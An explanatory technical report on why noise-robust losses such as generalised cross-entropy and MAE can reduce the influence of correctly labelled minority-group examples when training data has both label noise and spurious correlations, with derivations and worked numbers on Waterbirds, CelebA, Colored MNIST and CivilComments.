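# Noisy labels and spurious correlations together: why noise-robust losses can hurt minority-group accuracy

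## Groups, spurious features and wrong labels

The training data for an image classifier can have two faults. Some labels may be wrong, which is called *label noise*. An irrelevant feature, such as the scenery behind an animal, may also accompany one label so often that a classifier can do well using that feature alone, which is called a *spurious correlation*. The remedies for these faults conflict. Losses designed for label noise reduce the influence of examples whose labels have low probability under the model, but when there is a spurious correlation, some of the least probable examples are rare ones with correct labels.

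Suppose a model has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In its training data, nearly all the waterbirds appear against water and nearly all the landbirds against trees, and the model has come to rely on the background. Two of the training photographs have trees behind the bird and the label "waterbird". One shows a mallard and is labelled correctly, while the other shows a sparrow and is mislabelled. A model that uses only the background can't tell them apart, because both are land scenes with an improbable label. Yet the mallard should count for more in training, because it is evidence that the background can mislead, and the sparrow should count for less.

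### What an average hides

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average training loss, (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), where n is the number of examples and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training label. This loss is about 0.05 at p = 0.95 and about 3 at p = 0.05. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data contributes little to the average unless its losses are very large.

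The bird itself is a *core feature*: it determines the true label wherever the photograph was taken. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one *group* for each combination of label and spurious feature. Their Waterbirds dataset has four groups, with these training counts:

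| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are *majority examples*, which follow the spurious correlation. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are *minority examples*, which go against it. Many papers call these bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples.

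A model that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right. Its 240 errors are all the landbirds on water and all the waterbirds on land. Its *average accuracy*, the accuracy over the whole set, is therefore 95.0%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is zero.

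The gap is less extreme in trained networks, but it still exists. Networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM with standard settings fitted the Waterbirds training images perfectly in every group, but their test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues gave the test set equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The crude model scores 50% on that set. But when they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training data, which brings the same model back to about 95%.

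When labels are noisy, groups can be defined by either the true label or the given label. The sparrow belongs to the largest group, landbirds on land, by its true label, but to the smallest, waterbirds on land, by its given label. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) illustrate groups by background and true class in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, and "group" has that meaning from here on.

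### Kinds of label noise and two meanings of a rate

Wrong labels can be spread evenly or unevenly across groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form that covers both cases. With K classes and a noise rate η_g for group g, an example in that group keeps its true label with probability 1 − η_g and receives each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability η_g/(K − 1).

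If η_g is the same in every group, the noise is *symmetric*. Noise is *class-dependent* if the rate varies with the true class, as when annotators often mislabel landbirds as waterbirds but rarely mislabel waterbirds as landbirds. With more than two classes, some wrong labels are usually more likely than others. For example, people are more likely to confuse a wolf with a husky than with an unrelated object. The formula above does not cover this case because it spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes.

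*Group-concentrated* noise affects only particular groups, or affects them much more than others. Jo and colleagues confine it to minority groups, at rates up to 60%. In Waterbirds, a 60% rate would corrupt about 144 labels, or 3% of the training set, so most labels in a group can be wrong even when the overall noise rate is low.

Papers also define the noise rate η in different ways. Under one convention, which Jo and colleagues follow, each label changes to a *different* class with probability η, so the expected share of wrong labels is η. Under the other, the experimenter redraws each label uniformly over *all* classes with probability η. Some draws return the original label, so with K classes the expected share of wrong labels is η(K − 1)/K. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) uses the second convention in its formula, although its text describes η as the portion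 of labels flipped.

If a stated noise rate of 20% means that 20% of labels are redrawn uniformly from all classes, 18% of labels end up wrong with ten classes, but only 10% with two. In a two-class problem, redrawing every label leaves half of them right and destroys all the information, whereas flipping every label preserves the information but inverts it.

A single paper can use both conventions. Oh and colleagues flip the label with probability η in their theory, but in a small two-class experiment on synthetic data they assign random labels with probability 20%, which would make about 10% of all labels wrong if the draw covers both classes. In this report η is the share of labels that are actually wrong, so rates from redrawing experiments need converting before comparison.

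### The benchmarks

To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of a photograph collection and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. They labelled the birds by species, with seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, and put 95% of each class on its usual background, water or land.

Some of the dataset's original labels are wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and it provides a corrected version. Labels are assigned by species, so each mistake presumably affects every picture of that species. If the backgrounds were also chosen using the mistaken labels, most of these birds appear against water. A model that relies on the background would then predict the wrong label they already carry, so they would not stand out as errors, unlike the sparrow among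 the trees.

**CelebA.** The task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond in celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. The 162,770 training images consist of 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

The correlation is lopsided, since about 2% of the men are blond but only about 24% of the women are. The best guess from gender alone is therefore "not blond" for everybody, which is right for 85% of the images and wrong for every blond person. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) count non-blond women as a minority group because they go against the correlation, even though they are the largest group in the data. Jo and colleagues use the term only for blond men, which is more useful here.

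*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced **Colored MNIST**, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the spurious feature is a red or green tint. The order of construction matters. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes, the experimenter first deliberately flips each label with probability 0.25, then picks the colour to match the resulting label, even if it is wrong. The colour disagrees with that label in 20% of cases in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% at test time.

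Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape, which agrees with them only 75% of the time. *Fishr* (2021) notes that the same noise caps the test score, so a model that ignores colour and reads every digit correctly would still score only 75%.

Because the colour follows the noisy label, 25% of labels are wrong both among images whose colour fits the label and among those whose colour does not. The loss of a model that uses only colour therefore gives no information about which labels are wrong. Ahn and Yun use the same name for a different construction, in which as few as 1% of the examples go against the bias, and they add the wrong labels themselves.

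**CivilComments** is the only text dataset of the four, and the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features are mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White). Each identity has a toxic and a non-toxic group, and the resulting 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

Among the 269,038 training comments, the correlation varies considerably with the group mentioned. Jo and colleagues' counts show that about 31% of the comments that mention Black people are labeled toxic, against 9% of those that mention Christians. The labels come from cutting a graded toxicity score at one half, so they are bound to be debatable for comments near that threshold. This does not establish an error rate, however, and Jo and colleagues name only Colored MNIST and Waterbirds as benchmarks that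 already contain wrong labels.

For this reason, most experiments on the combined problem add artificial noise, usually symmetric, to Waterbirds or CelebA. This lets experimenters set the noise rate and know which labels are wrong. The artificial noise may not resemble human errors, which tend to depend on species names or occur in borderline cases. Oh and colleagues cite error rates of up to 40% in image datasets labelled by people. They also test their method on measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where the noise comes from the laboratory, but this is an exception and a regression problem.

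### Two opposed readings of a high loss

Research on noisy labels starts from this assumption:

> **High loss means mislabelled.** Examples with a low loss probably have correct labels, and examples with a high loss probably have wrong ones.

*Small-loss selection* trains only on low-loss examples, on the assumption that high-loss examples are probably mislabelled. Noise-robust losses such as generalised cross-entropy rely on the same assumption but keep every example, limiting the influence of those whose labels the model gives low probability. The assumption is sensible if label noise is the only irregularity in the data, because networks tend to fit the regular pattern before they memorise exceptions.

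Research on spurious correlations starts elsewhere:

> **High loss means minority.** Examples with a high loss probably belong to groups in which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer.

*High-loss upweighting* gives extra weight to high-loss examples. Liu and colleagues, for instance, train a network briefly, collect the images it misclassifies, and repeat those images many times when training a second network. With the original Waterbirds labels, the collected images included 87.5% of the training set's waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of the collected images, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

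The assumption has support, but it holds only loosely, even without added noise. Four fifths of the collection came from other groups, and waterbirds on water were also over-represented, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the waterbird label. In CivilComments, every toxic group appeared about 8.5 times as often among the misclassified comments as in the training data, and every non-toxic group less than a tenth as often. High loss in that dataset was therefore a better sign of the rarer label than of a comment that goes against the correlation.

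Ahn and Yun call the two remedies "exact opposites", since one emphasises the examples that are hard to learn and the other reduces their influence. The clash is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a model uses only the background, and its probabilities match the original Waterbirds counts. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 56 have the label "waterbird", so the model gives that label a probability of 1.6%. Four kinds of photograph with a land background then come out as follows:

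| Bird | Given label | Probability of given label | Cross-entropy | Desired influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | landbird | 98.4% | 0.02 | ordinary |
| Waterbird | waterbird | 1.6% | 4.15 | more |
| Landbird | waterbird | 1.6% | 4.15 | less |
| Waterbird | landbird | 98.4% | 0.02 | less |

The middle rows describe the mallard and the sparrow. The last row covers minority examples with wrong labels. Ahn and Yun treat these as hard to learn, but with two classes the wrong label matches the background, so the loss is low.

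How often each assumption is right depends on the counts. Symmetric noise of only 1.6% produces as many mislabelled landbirds on land as correctly labelled waterbirds on land. At 10%, there are about seven times as many, roughly 350 against 50. Over the whole training set, about 670 images would then have a label that contradicts the background, of which some 455 would be mislabelled and 216 would be correctly labelled minority examples. Discarding all 670 would remove most of the wrong labels, along with nine tenths of the minority examples. Upweighting them would give those minority examples more weight, but two thirds of the added weight would go to wrong labels.

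## How noise-robust losses discount examples

If a model relies on the background, the mallard and the sparrow have the same cross-entropy, 4.15. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each photograph changes the model. A classifier computes one score per class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function converts the K logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k)/Σ_j exp(z_j). Under cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the label's own logit is −(1 − p), where p is the label's probability, so a training step pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − p, the example's *pull*. The mallard and the sparrow each have a pull of 0.98, about sixty times that of an ordinary landbird on land.

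### Why cross-entropy fits wrong labels

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and its gradient grows as p, the probability the model assigns to the given label, falls. One example at p = 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, as much as 135 examples at p = 0.95 combined. This emphasis is useful when every label is right, because training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned, but it also makes training concentrate on any wrong labels. A large network has enough capacity to memorise them, and the training loss approaches zero only once it has.

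In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) tracked this process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% label noise. Under cross-entropy, the average probability that the network assigned to the wrong labels stayed low at first, then rose quickly once the network began to overfit. Under their loss, it stayed much lower.

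### The symmetry condition

The theory behind noise-robust losses comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss L *symmetric* if its sum over all possible labels is the same constant C, whatever the input x and whatever the model f:

Σ_k L(f(x), k) = C

The loss 1 − p is symmetric because the probabilities add up to 1, so its sum over all K classes is always K − 1. Mean absolute error (MAE) is 2 − 2p, which is twice this loss. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With two classes, its sum is 1.39 when the probabilities are equal and 4.62 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more certain.

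Let R(f) be the expected loss of model f on true labels and R_η(f) its expected loss under symmetric noise at rate η. Since this noise spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 labels other than the true label y,

R_η(f) = (1 − η) R(f) + η/(K − 1) · E[Σ_{k≠y} L(f(x), k)].

By symmetry, the sum inside the brackets equals C − L(f(x), y), which gives

R_η(f) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f).

The first term is the same for every model, and the factor in front of R(f) is positive as long as η < (K − 1)/K. Models therefore rank in the same order under the noisy risk as under the clean risk, and the two risks have the same minimiser. For example, with ten classes, 40% noise and the loss 1 − p, R_η = 0.4 + 0.556 R. The limit is 50% noise for two classes and 90% for ten. At that limit, the true label is only as frequent as each wrong label.

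The result holds for any data distribution and model family, but it requires symmetric noise. If the noise rate varies between inputs, the proof by Ghosh and colleagues also needs a model whose clean risk is exactly zero. Without one, they can only show that the clean risk of the noisy minimiser is at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where ρ is the lowest achievable clean risk, K is the number of classes and η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. With two classes and η_max = 40%, this allows five times the lowest achievable risk. With two classes and a rate above 50%, the bound no longer applies, so it would not cover the 60% rate that Jo and colleagues apply to minority groups. For class-dependent noise, the proof again needs a clean risk of zero, and each wrong label must be less frequent than the right one. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-risk condition is restrictive,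 though they found symmetric losses fairly robust in experiments where it might not hold.

The theorem also concerns average risk. On Waterbirds, under the loss 1 − p, misclassifying every waterbird on land adds at most 0.012 to the average. If the minimiser on clean labels has low accuracy on a small group, the theorem guarantees that the minimiser on noisy labels does too. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi) similarly criticises methods for noisy labels in general for aiming at the best overall model without regard to performance in each group.

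Another limitation is that the theorem describes expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network can bring the average of 1 − p to zero by giving probability 1 to every training label, right or wrong, and this also brings cross-entropy to zero. A symmetric loss therefore does not rule out memorisation. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, cross-entropy would also do well. At 40% symmetric noise in ten classes, the model would assign a probability of 0.6 to the right class and about 0.044 to each of the others, so it would still predict the right class.

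Much of the practical difference between the losses must then come from how training proceeds. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) supports this by showing that changing only the learning-rate schedule can make robust losses vulnerable to noise and make cross-entropy appear robust.

### Generalised cross-entropy

MAE is robust in theory but trains poorly. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise, and for 0 < q ≤ 1 they defined generalised cross-entropy (GCE) as

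L_q = (1 − p^q)/q.

For small q, p^q = exp(q log p) is approximately 1 + q log p, so L_q approaches −log p, which is cross-entropy. At q = 1, L_q is 1 − p, which is MAE up to a factor of 2. Values at p = 0.05 can be used to check whether a description has swapped these two cases. Cross-entropy is 3.00 there, while L_q is 2.95 for q = 0.01 and 0.95 for q = 1.

The loss has a maximum of 1/q, which it reaches at p = 0. For q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments, the maximum is 1.43. When the model assigns a label probability p = 0.001, the loss is 1.42, compared with 6.9 under cross-entropy.

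The slope shows the discount more directly. The derivative of L_q with respect to p is −p^(q−1), and that of cross-entropy is −1/p. The first is p^q times the second, and the same factor carries through to every parameter of the network. Since the derivative of p with respect to the label's logit is p(1 − p), the pull of GCE is p^q(1 − p). It compares with the other two losses as follows, taking MAE in the form 1 − p:

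| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.308 | 0.180 | 0.117 |
| MAE | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.048 |

The values are best compared within each row, because multiplying a whole row by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. Under cross-entropy, an example at p = 0.05 has nearly twice the pull of one at p = 0.5. Under GCE it has 38% of the pull, and under MAE 19%. The pull under GCE is greatest at p = q/(1 + q), about 0.41 here, and falls toward zero as p decreases from there. An example at p = 0.05 is still not negligible under GCE, since its pull is slightly greater than that of an example the model fits well, at p = 0.9.

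When Zhang and Sabuncu describe MAE as treating every example equally, they are referring to the slope of the loss with respect to p, which is −1 for every example. The last row differs because the network changes p through its logits, and near p = 0 a change in the logits hardly moves p. Ou and Zhang separate the direction of each example's gradient from its weight and obtain a weight of p(1 − p) for MAE, which favours examples of moderate difficulty.

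GCE gives up some of the theoretical guarantee, because its sum over labels is constant only at q = 1. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum lies between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu use these limits to show that, under symmetric noise, the clean risk of the noisy minimiser exceeds the best possible by at most

η(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK)).

For ten classes and 40% noise, the bound is 0.11. For two classes at the same noise rate it is 0.66, which is useless because a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a GCE loss of only 0.55. At 10% noise, the two-class bound falls to 0.04. So on two-class benchmarks like Waterbirds, the guarantee is useful only at low noise rates.

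The losses also differ in where the model settles when identical inputs carry conflicting labels. If a fraction w_k of the inputs have label k, minimising the average of L_q gives predicted probabilities proportional to w_k^(1/(1−q)). With an 80/20 split between two labels, cross-entropy gives the more common label a probability of 0.80, GCE with q = 0.7 gives it 0.99, and MAE gives it 1. GCE therefore comes close to a majority vote, which is desirable if the 20% are mistakes.

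### From discounting to removal

Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version, in which the loss is constant at (1 − k^q)/q whenever p is at or below a threshold k, which they set to 0.5. A constant loss has zero gradient, so examples with p ≤ k have no effect on training.

This rule would discard almost every example if applied from the first step, because an untrained network with ten classes gives each label a probability of around 0.1. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore trained on all the data for the first 40 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10, and for the first 80 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They then reselected the examples every 10 epochs, keeping those with p above k. In a two-class problem, a threshold of 0.5 removes exactly the examples that the current model misclassifies, which are the ones Liu and colleagues repeat many times in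 *Just Train Twice*.

The truncated loss is close to small-loss selection. Self-paced learning, a common form of selection, gives each example a weight v_i of 0 or 1 and minimises Σ v_i ℓ_i − λ Σ v_i over both the weights and the model. For a fixed model, the best choice is v_i = 1 if ℓ_i is below λ and v_i = 0 otherwise. Substituting these weights gives Σ min(ℓ_i, λ) minus a constant. Selection with a fixed threshold is therefore the same as training with a capped loss, and when ℓ_i is GCE, that capped loss is the truncated loss.

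*MentorNet* (2017) cites a general proof that self-paced learning minimises a robust loss. In its own method, a second network assigns each example's weight, and the learned weight drops sharply once the loss passes a certain value. Other selection methods keep a fixed share of the data, such as the 80% with the lowest losses. They discard the other 20% even if the network fits every example tolerably well, so the user needs a rough estimate of the noise rate.

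Other noise-robust losses fall between cross-entropy and outright removal. *Symmetric cross-entropy* adds reverse cross-entropy to ordinary cross-entropy. According to *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), reverse cross-entropy is a variant of MAE, so symmetric cross-entropy mixes cross-entropy and MAE. Despite its name, it does not satisfy the symmetry condition. It discounts examples less severely than GCE because the cross-entropy term keeps its full gradient however small p becomes.

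The methods can be compared by the share of cross-entropy's pull that each retains:

| Method | Share retained | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 100% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, equal mix | (1 + p)/2 | 53% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | p^0.7 | 12% |
| MAE | p | 5% |
| Truncated GCE, k = 0.5 | 0 up to p = 0.5, then p^0.7 | 0% |
| Small-loss selection | 0 above the threshold, otherwise 1 | 0%, if the threshold is below 3.0 |

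The *alpha-loss* is the same family as GCE under another name. Its formula is α/(α − 1) · (1 − p^((α−1)/α)), which becomes L_q when q = 1 − 1/α. Setting α = 1 gives cross-entropy, q = 0.7 corresponds to α ≈ 3.33, and the loss approaches MAE as α grows. Values of α above 1 discount high-loss examples relative to cross-entropy. The formula also allows α below 1, which makes q negative and the factor p^q greater than 1, so the loss gives improbable examples *more* weight than cross-entropy does.

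Under GCE, a discounted example can still help raise its own label's probability, p. At p = 0.05 the label keeps some pull, and its pull grows until p reaches 0.41. Once a selection rule has removed an example, that example can return only if training on the *other* examples happens to raise its probability. Because wrong labels also keep some pull under GCE, it delays their memorisation without necessarily preventing it. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, trained with GCE on versions of CIFAR-100 with artificial and human label errors. In several settings, test accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to gradual overfitting.

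Zhang and Sabuncu's 2018 results already showed that GCE's advantage over cross-entropy can depend on when training stops. Most of their scores come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a stated noise rate of 40%, GCE scored 87.1% by that measure and cross-entropy 81.9%. In a separate test with a smaller network, they reported accuracy after the final epoch, where GCE reached 64.8%, cross-entropy 62.4%, MAE 74.3% and truncated GCE 79.1%.

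However, a loss can tolerate noise without discounting any examples. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, study the *multi-class unhinged loss*, which is the average of all the logits minus the label's logit. It is symmetric because it sums to zero over the labels. Its pull is 1 − 1/K for every example, whatever probability the model gives the label. As they explain, this loss resists noise by maintaining the influence of well-fitted examples, whereas MAE reduces the influence of badly fitted ones. The unhinged loss has no lower bound, so in practice they had to normalise the logits, which changes the gradients somewhat. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for MAE, 74.3% for GCE and 69.7% for cross-entropy.

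### The cost of a strong discount

A loss that ignores improbable labels also ignores most labels at the start of training, when the network has learned nothing. An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of roughly 1/K, so the pull of a typical example at that stage depends on the number of classes:

| Classes | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
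| 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |

With a hundred classes, the MAE gradient on each example starts at about a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient. The learning rate may decay to near zero before the network has learned even basic patterns. This *underfitting* can occur even when every label is correct. In Ou and Zhang's 2023 experiments, MAE reached 92% test accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 but only 10% on clean CIFAR-100, where cross-entropy reached 71%. Accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images was also 10%, so the network had failed to learn even the examples it was trained on. In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu trained with MAE on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 epochs and reached at most 38.3% accuracy, which cross-entropy exceeded within 7 epochs.

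If small initial pulls cause the underfitting, increasing them should reduce it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, tried this by adding a constant to the label's logit during training. They chose the constant from the number of classes alone, so that the average probability of the given label starts at 0.15. MAE then outperformed cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 even without label noise. Ou and Zhang also made badly underfitting losses competitive by adapting their weights to the number of classes. Both changes leave MAE's other properties largely intact, which makes the small pull a convincing explanation.

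More recent scores show the trade-off, and how much it depends on the training settings. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report these test accuracies under symmetric noise:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| GCE | 93.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |

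MAE is the best of the three on noisy CIFAR-10 but performs very poorly on CIFAR-100. GCE scores 16 points below cross-entropy on clean CIFAR-100, but that gap probably overstates its weakness, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned each loss at 80% noise and kept those settings for all other noise rates. In Ou and Zhang's comparison, which used settings tuned on CIFAR-100, the gap was one point. The learning-rate schedule also affects the results. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues replaced a gradual decline with a single late drop, GCE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise rose from 56.4% to 64.1%, while cross-entropy's rose only from 47.8% to 50.6%.

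Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes, so the slow start is a minor problem there. MAE's initial gradient is half as large as cross-entropy's, and GCE's is more than half as large. The number of classes therefore would not explain a poor result for GCE on these datasets.

### Minimax generalised cross-entropy

In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute underfitting to the shape of the loss. GCE is not convex in the logits. It flattens as p approaches 0, so a badly fitted example produces almost no gradient. Non-convexity is hard to avoid under the symmetry condition. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, among losses that treat all classes alike and never increase as the label's logit rises, the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric one, apart from rescaling and trivial cases.

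Bondugula and colleagues keep the formula (1 − p^q)/q but change how the model turns logits into probabilities. They look for the classifier with the lowest *worst-case* average loss over a set of possible data distributions, namely those in which the average features are close to the averages measured in the training data. The solution replaces softmax with

p_k = (1 + q(z_k + φ))₊^(1/q),

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero, and φ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no general formula for φ, so the algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving an interval. As q approaches 0, the expression turns back into softmax and the loss into cross-entropy. For other values of q, the training loss becomes −z_y − φ, where z_y is the label's logit, and this is convex.

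Minimax GCE learned faster than ordinary GCE on clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It was also clearly more accurate on WebVision, a set of web images with natural label errors. With q tuned for each method, the gains in accuracy were smaller. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, minimax GCE reached 52.7%, ordinary GCE 51.4% and cross-entropy 42.3%. Ordinary GCE was slightly more accurate on noisy CIFAR-10 and about a point better on noisy FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Minimax GCE improved calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, more than accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, its calibration error was 23.5%, compared with 37.2% for ordinary GCE, although cross-entropy's was only 6.1%.

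A convex loss's pull on the label's logit cannot shrink as that logit falls, so, unlike GCE, it cannot favour examples of moderate difficulty over improbable ones. The gradient that Bondugula and colleagues derive gives a pull of 1 − p_y^(1−q)/Σ_k p_k^(1−q), where p_y is the label's probability. With two classes and q = 0.7, the pull is 0.34 at p = 0.9, 0.50 at p = 0.5, 0.66 at p = 0.1 and 0.71 at p = 0.05. This range is much narrower than under cross-entropy, mainly because well-fitted examples keep more of their influence, but the least probable labels still pull hardest. The mallard and the sparrow, both at p = 0.016, would each have a pull of 0.78, compared with 0.05 under ordinary GCE.

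## Why rare correct examples lose influence under these losses

The mallard's pull falls from 0.98 under cross-entropy to 0.05 under GCE with q = 0.7. When a model relies on the background, correctly labeled minority photographs are among those that lose the largest share of their pull. A higher learning rate doesn't correct this imbalance because it scales every example's pull by the same factor.

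### Minority examples lose most of their advantage in pull

Suppose a two-class model uses only the spurious feature and gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that this feature suggests. It then gives the dataset label a probability of 0.9 on a majority example and 0.1 on a minority example. Under cross-entropy, the minority example's gradient with respect to the logits is 9 times as large as the majority example's, but under GCE with q = 0.7 it is only 1.9 times as large. In general, a ratio of R under cross-entropy becomes R^(1−q) under GCE. With q = 0.7, a ratio of 99 falls to about 4. Under MAE, the ratio is always 1.

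Minority examples need larger individual gradients because there are so few of them. If 95% of the examples follow the correlation, a model that sees only the spurious feature settles under cross-entropy at a probability of 0.95 for the labels of majority examples and 0.05 for those of minority examples. Each minority example then has a gradient 19 times as large as a majority example's, but majority examples are 19 times as numerous, so the two groups' gradients cancel. At the same probabilities under generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a minority example's gradient is only 2.4 times as large. The majority's total gradient is therefore 7.9 times the minority's, and training continues to strengthen the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

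### Failing a small group has a maximum cost

GCE never exceeds 1/q, so a group with 5% of the data can add at most 0.05/q to a model's average loss, even if the model fails on it completely. For q = 0.7, that maximum is 0.071. Under cross-entropy, the same group adds 0.35 if the model assigns every label in it probability p = 0.001, and more as p falls.

The two losses have different scales, so it is fairer to compare the share of each initial loss that remains when a model uses only the spurious feature. An untrained two-class model that gives every label a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and a GCE of 0.55. If the spurious feature is right 95% of the time, the best model that uses only that feature has a cross-entropy of 0.20 and a GCE of 0.07. That leaves 29% of the initial cross-entropy for the core feature to remove, but only 13% of the initial GCE. If the minority makes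 up 1% of the data instead of 5%, these shares fall to 8% and 2.6%.

This difference matters most when something makes the remaining examples harder to fit, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or a limited number of training steps. Without either, a large network can still lower its GCE by fitting the minority, so the maximum does not prevent it from learning these examples eventually.

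### GCE exaggerates the frequencies in the data

The previous section stated where a model settles when identical inputs carry conflicting labels. The derivation is short, and it applies directly to a spurious feature. Take all the inputs that share one value of the feature, and let w_k be the fraction of them with label k. A model that sees only this feature must give them all the same probabilities p_k. Its average loss on them is

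Σ_k w_k (1 − p_k^q)/q,

which is smallest when Σ_k w_k p_k^q is largest. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the maximum for 0 < q < 1 requires the derivative q·w_k·p_k^(q−1) to have the same value for every label. Solving for p_k gives

p_k ∝ w_k^(1/(1−q)).

For a spurious feature that is right with frequency r, the label it suggests therefore gets a probability proportional to r^(1/(1−q)). Under cross-entropy the exponent is 1, and the model reproduces the frequencies. For q = 0.7 it is 10/3. With two classes and r = 0.95, the two terms are 0.843 and 0.000046, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. The choice of q has a large effect:

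| q | Best probability for a minority label | Pull of a minority example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.0028 | 0.052 |
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

At this optimum, a minority example still pulls 19 times as hard as a majority example under either loss, because the two groups' total pulls must balance. But both pulls are much smaller in absolute size under GCE. This also slows learning of the core feature, because every correctly labelled photograph shows the right kind of bird, so every pull also moves the model toward using the bird. The average pull across all examples is 0.095 under cross-entropy and about 0.0001 under GCE, roughly 900 times less. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, so they may offset part of this reduction.

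On the Waterbirds dataset, the rarer of the two minority groups would suffer more. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the photographs with a land background, so a model that sees only the background and minimises GCE with q = 0.7 would give the waterbird label a probability of about one in a million on those photographs. Landbirds make up 14.8% of the photographs with a water background, and their label would get a probability of about three in a thousand.

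Wrong labels weaken the effect by making the spurious feature less reliable. With 10% symmetric noise, 11.3% of the land photographs are labeled "waterbird", and the optimal probability for that label under GCE rises to about 0.001, which is still a hundredth of what cross-entropy would give it. Most of these labels are mistakes like the sparrow's and should be suppressed, but the mallard's correct label gets the same probability.

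Training may stop long before it reaches these values, because all the pulls shrink along the way. But by that stage, GCE already gives a minority example much less pull than cross-entropy does. At p = 0.01, the pull is 0.04 under GCE and 0.99 under cross-entropy.

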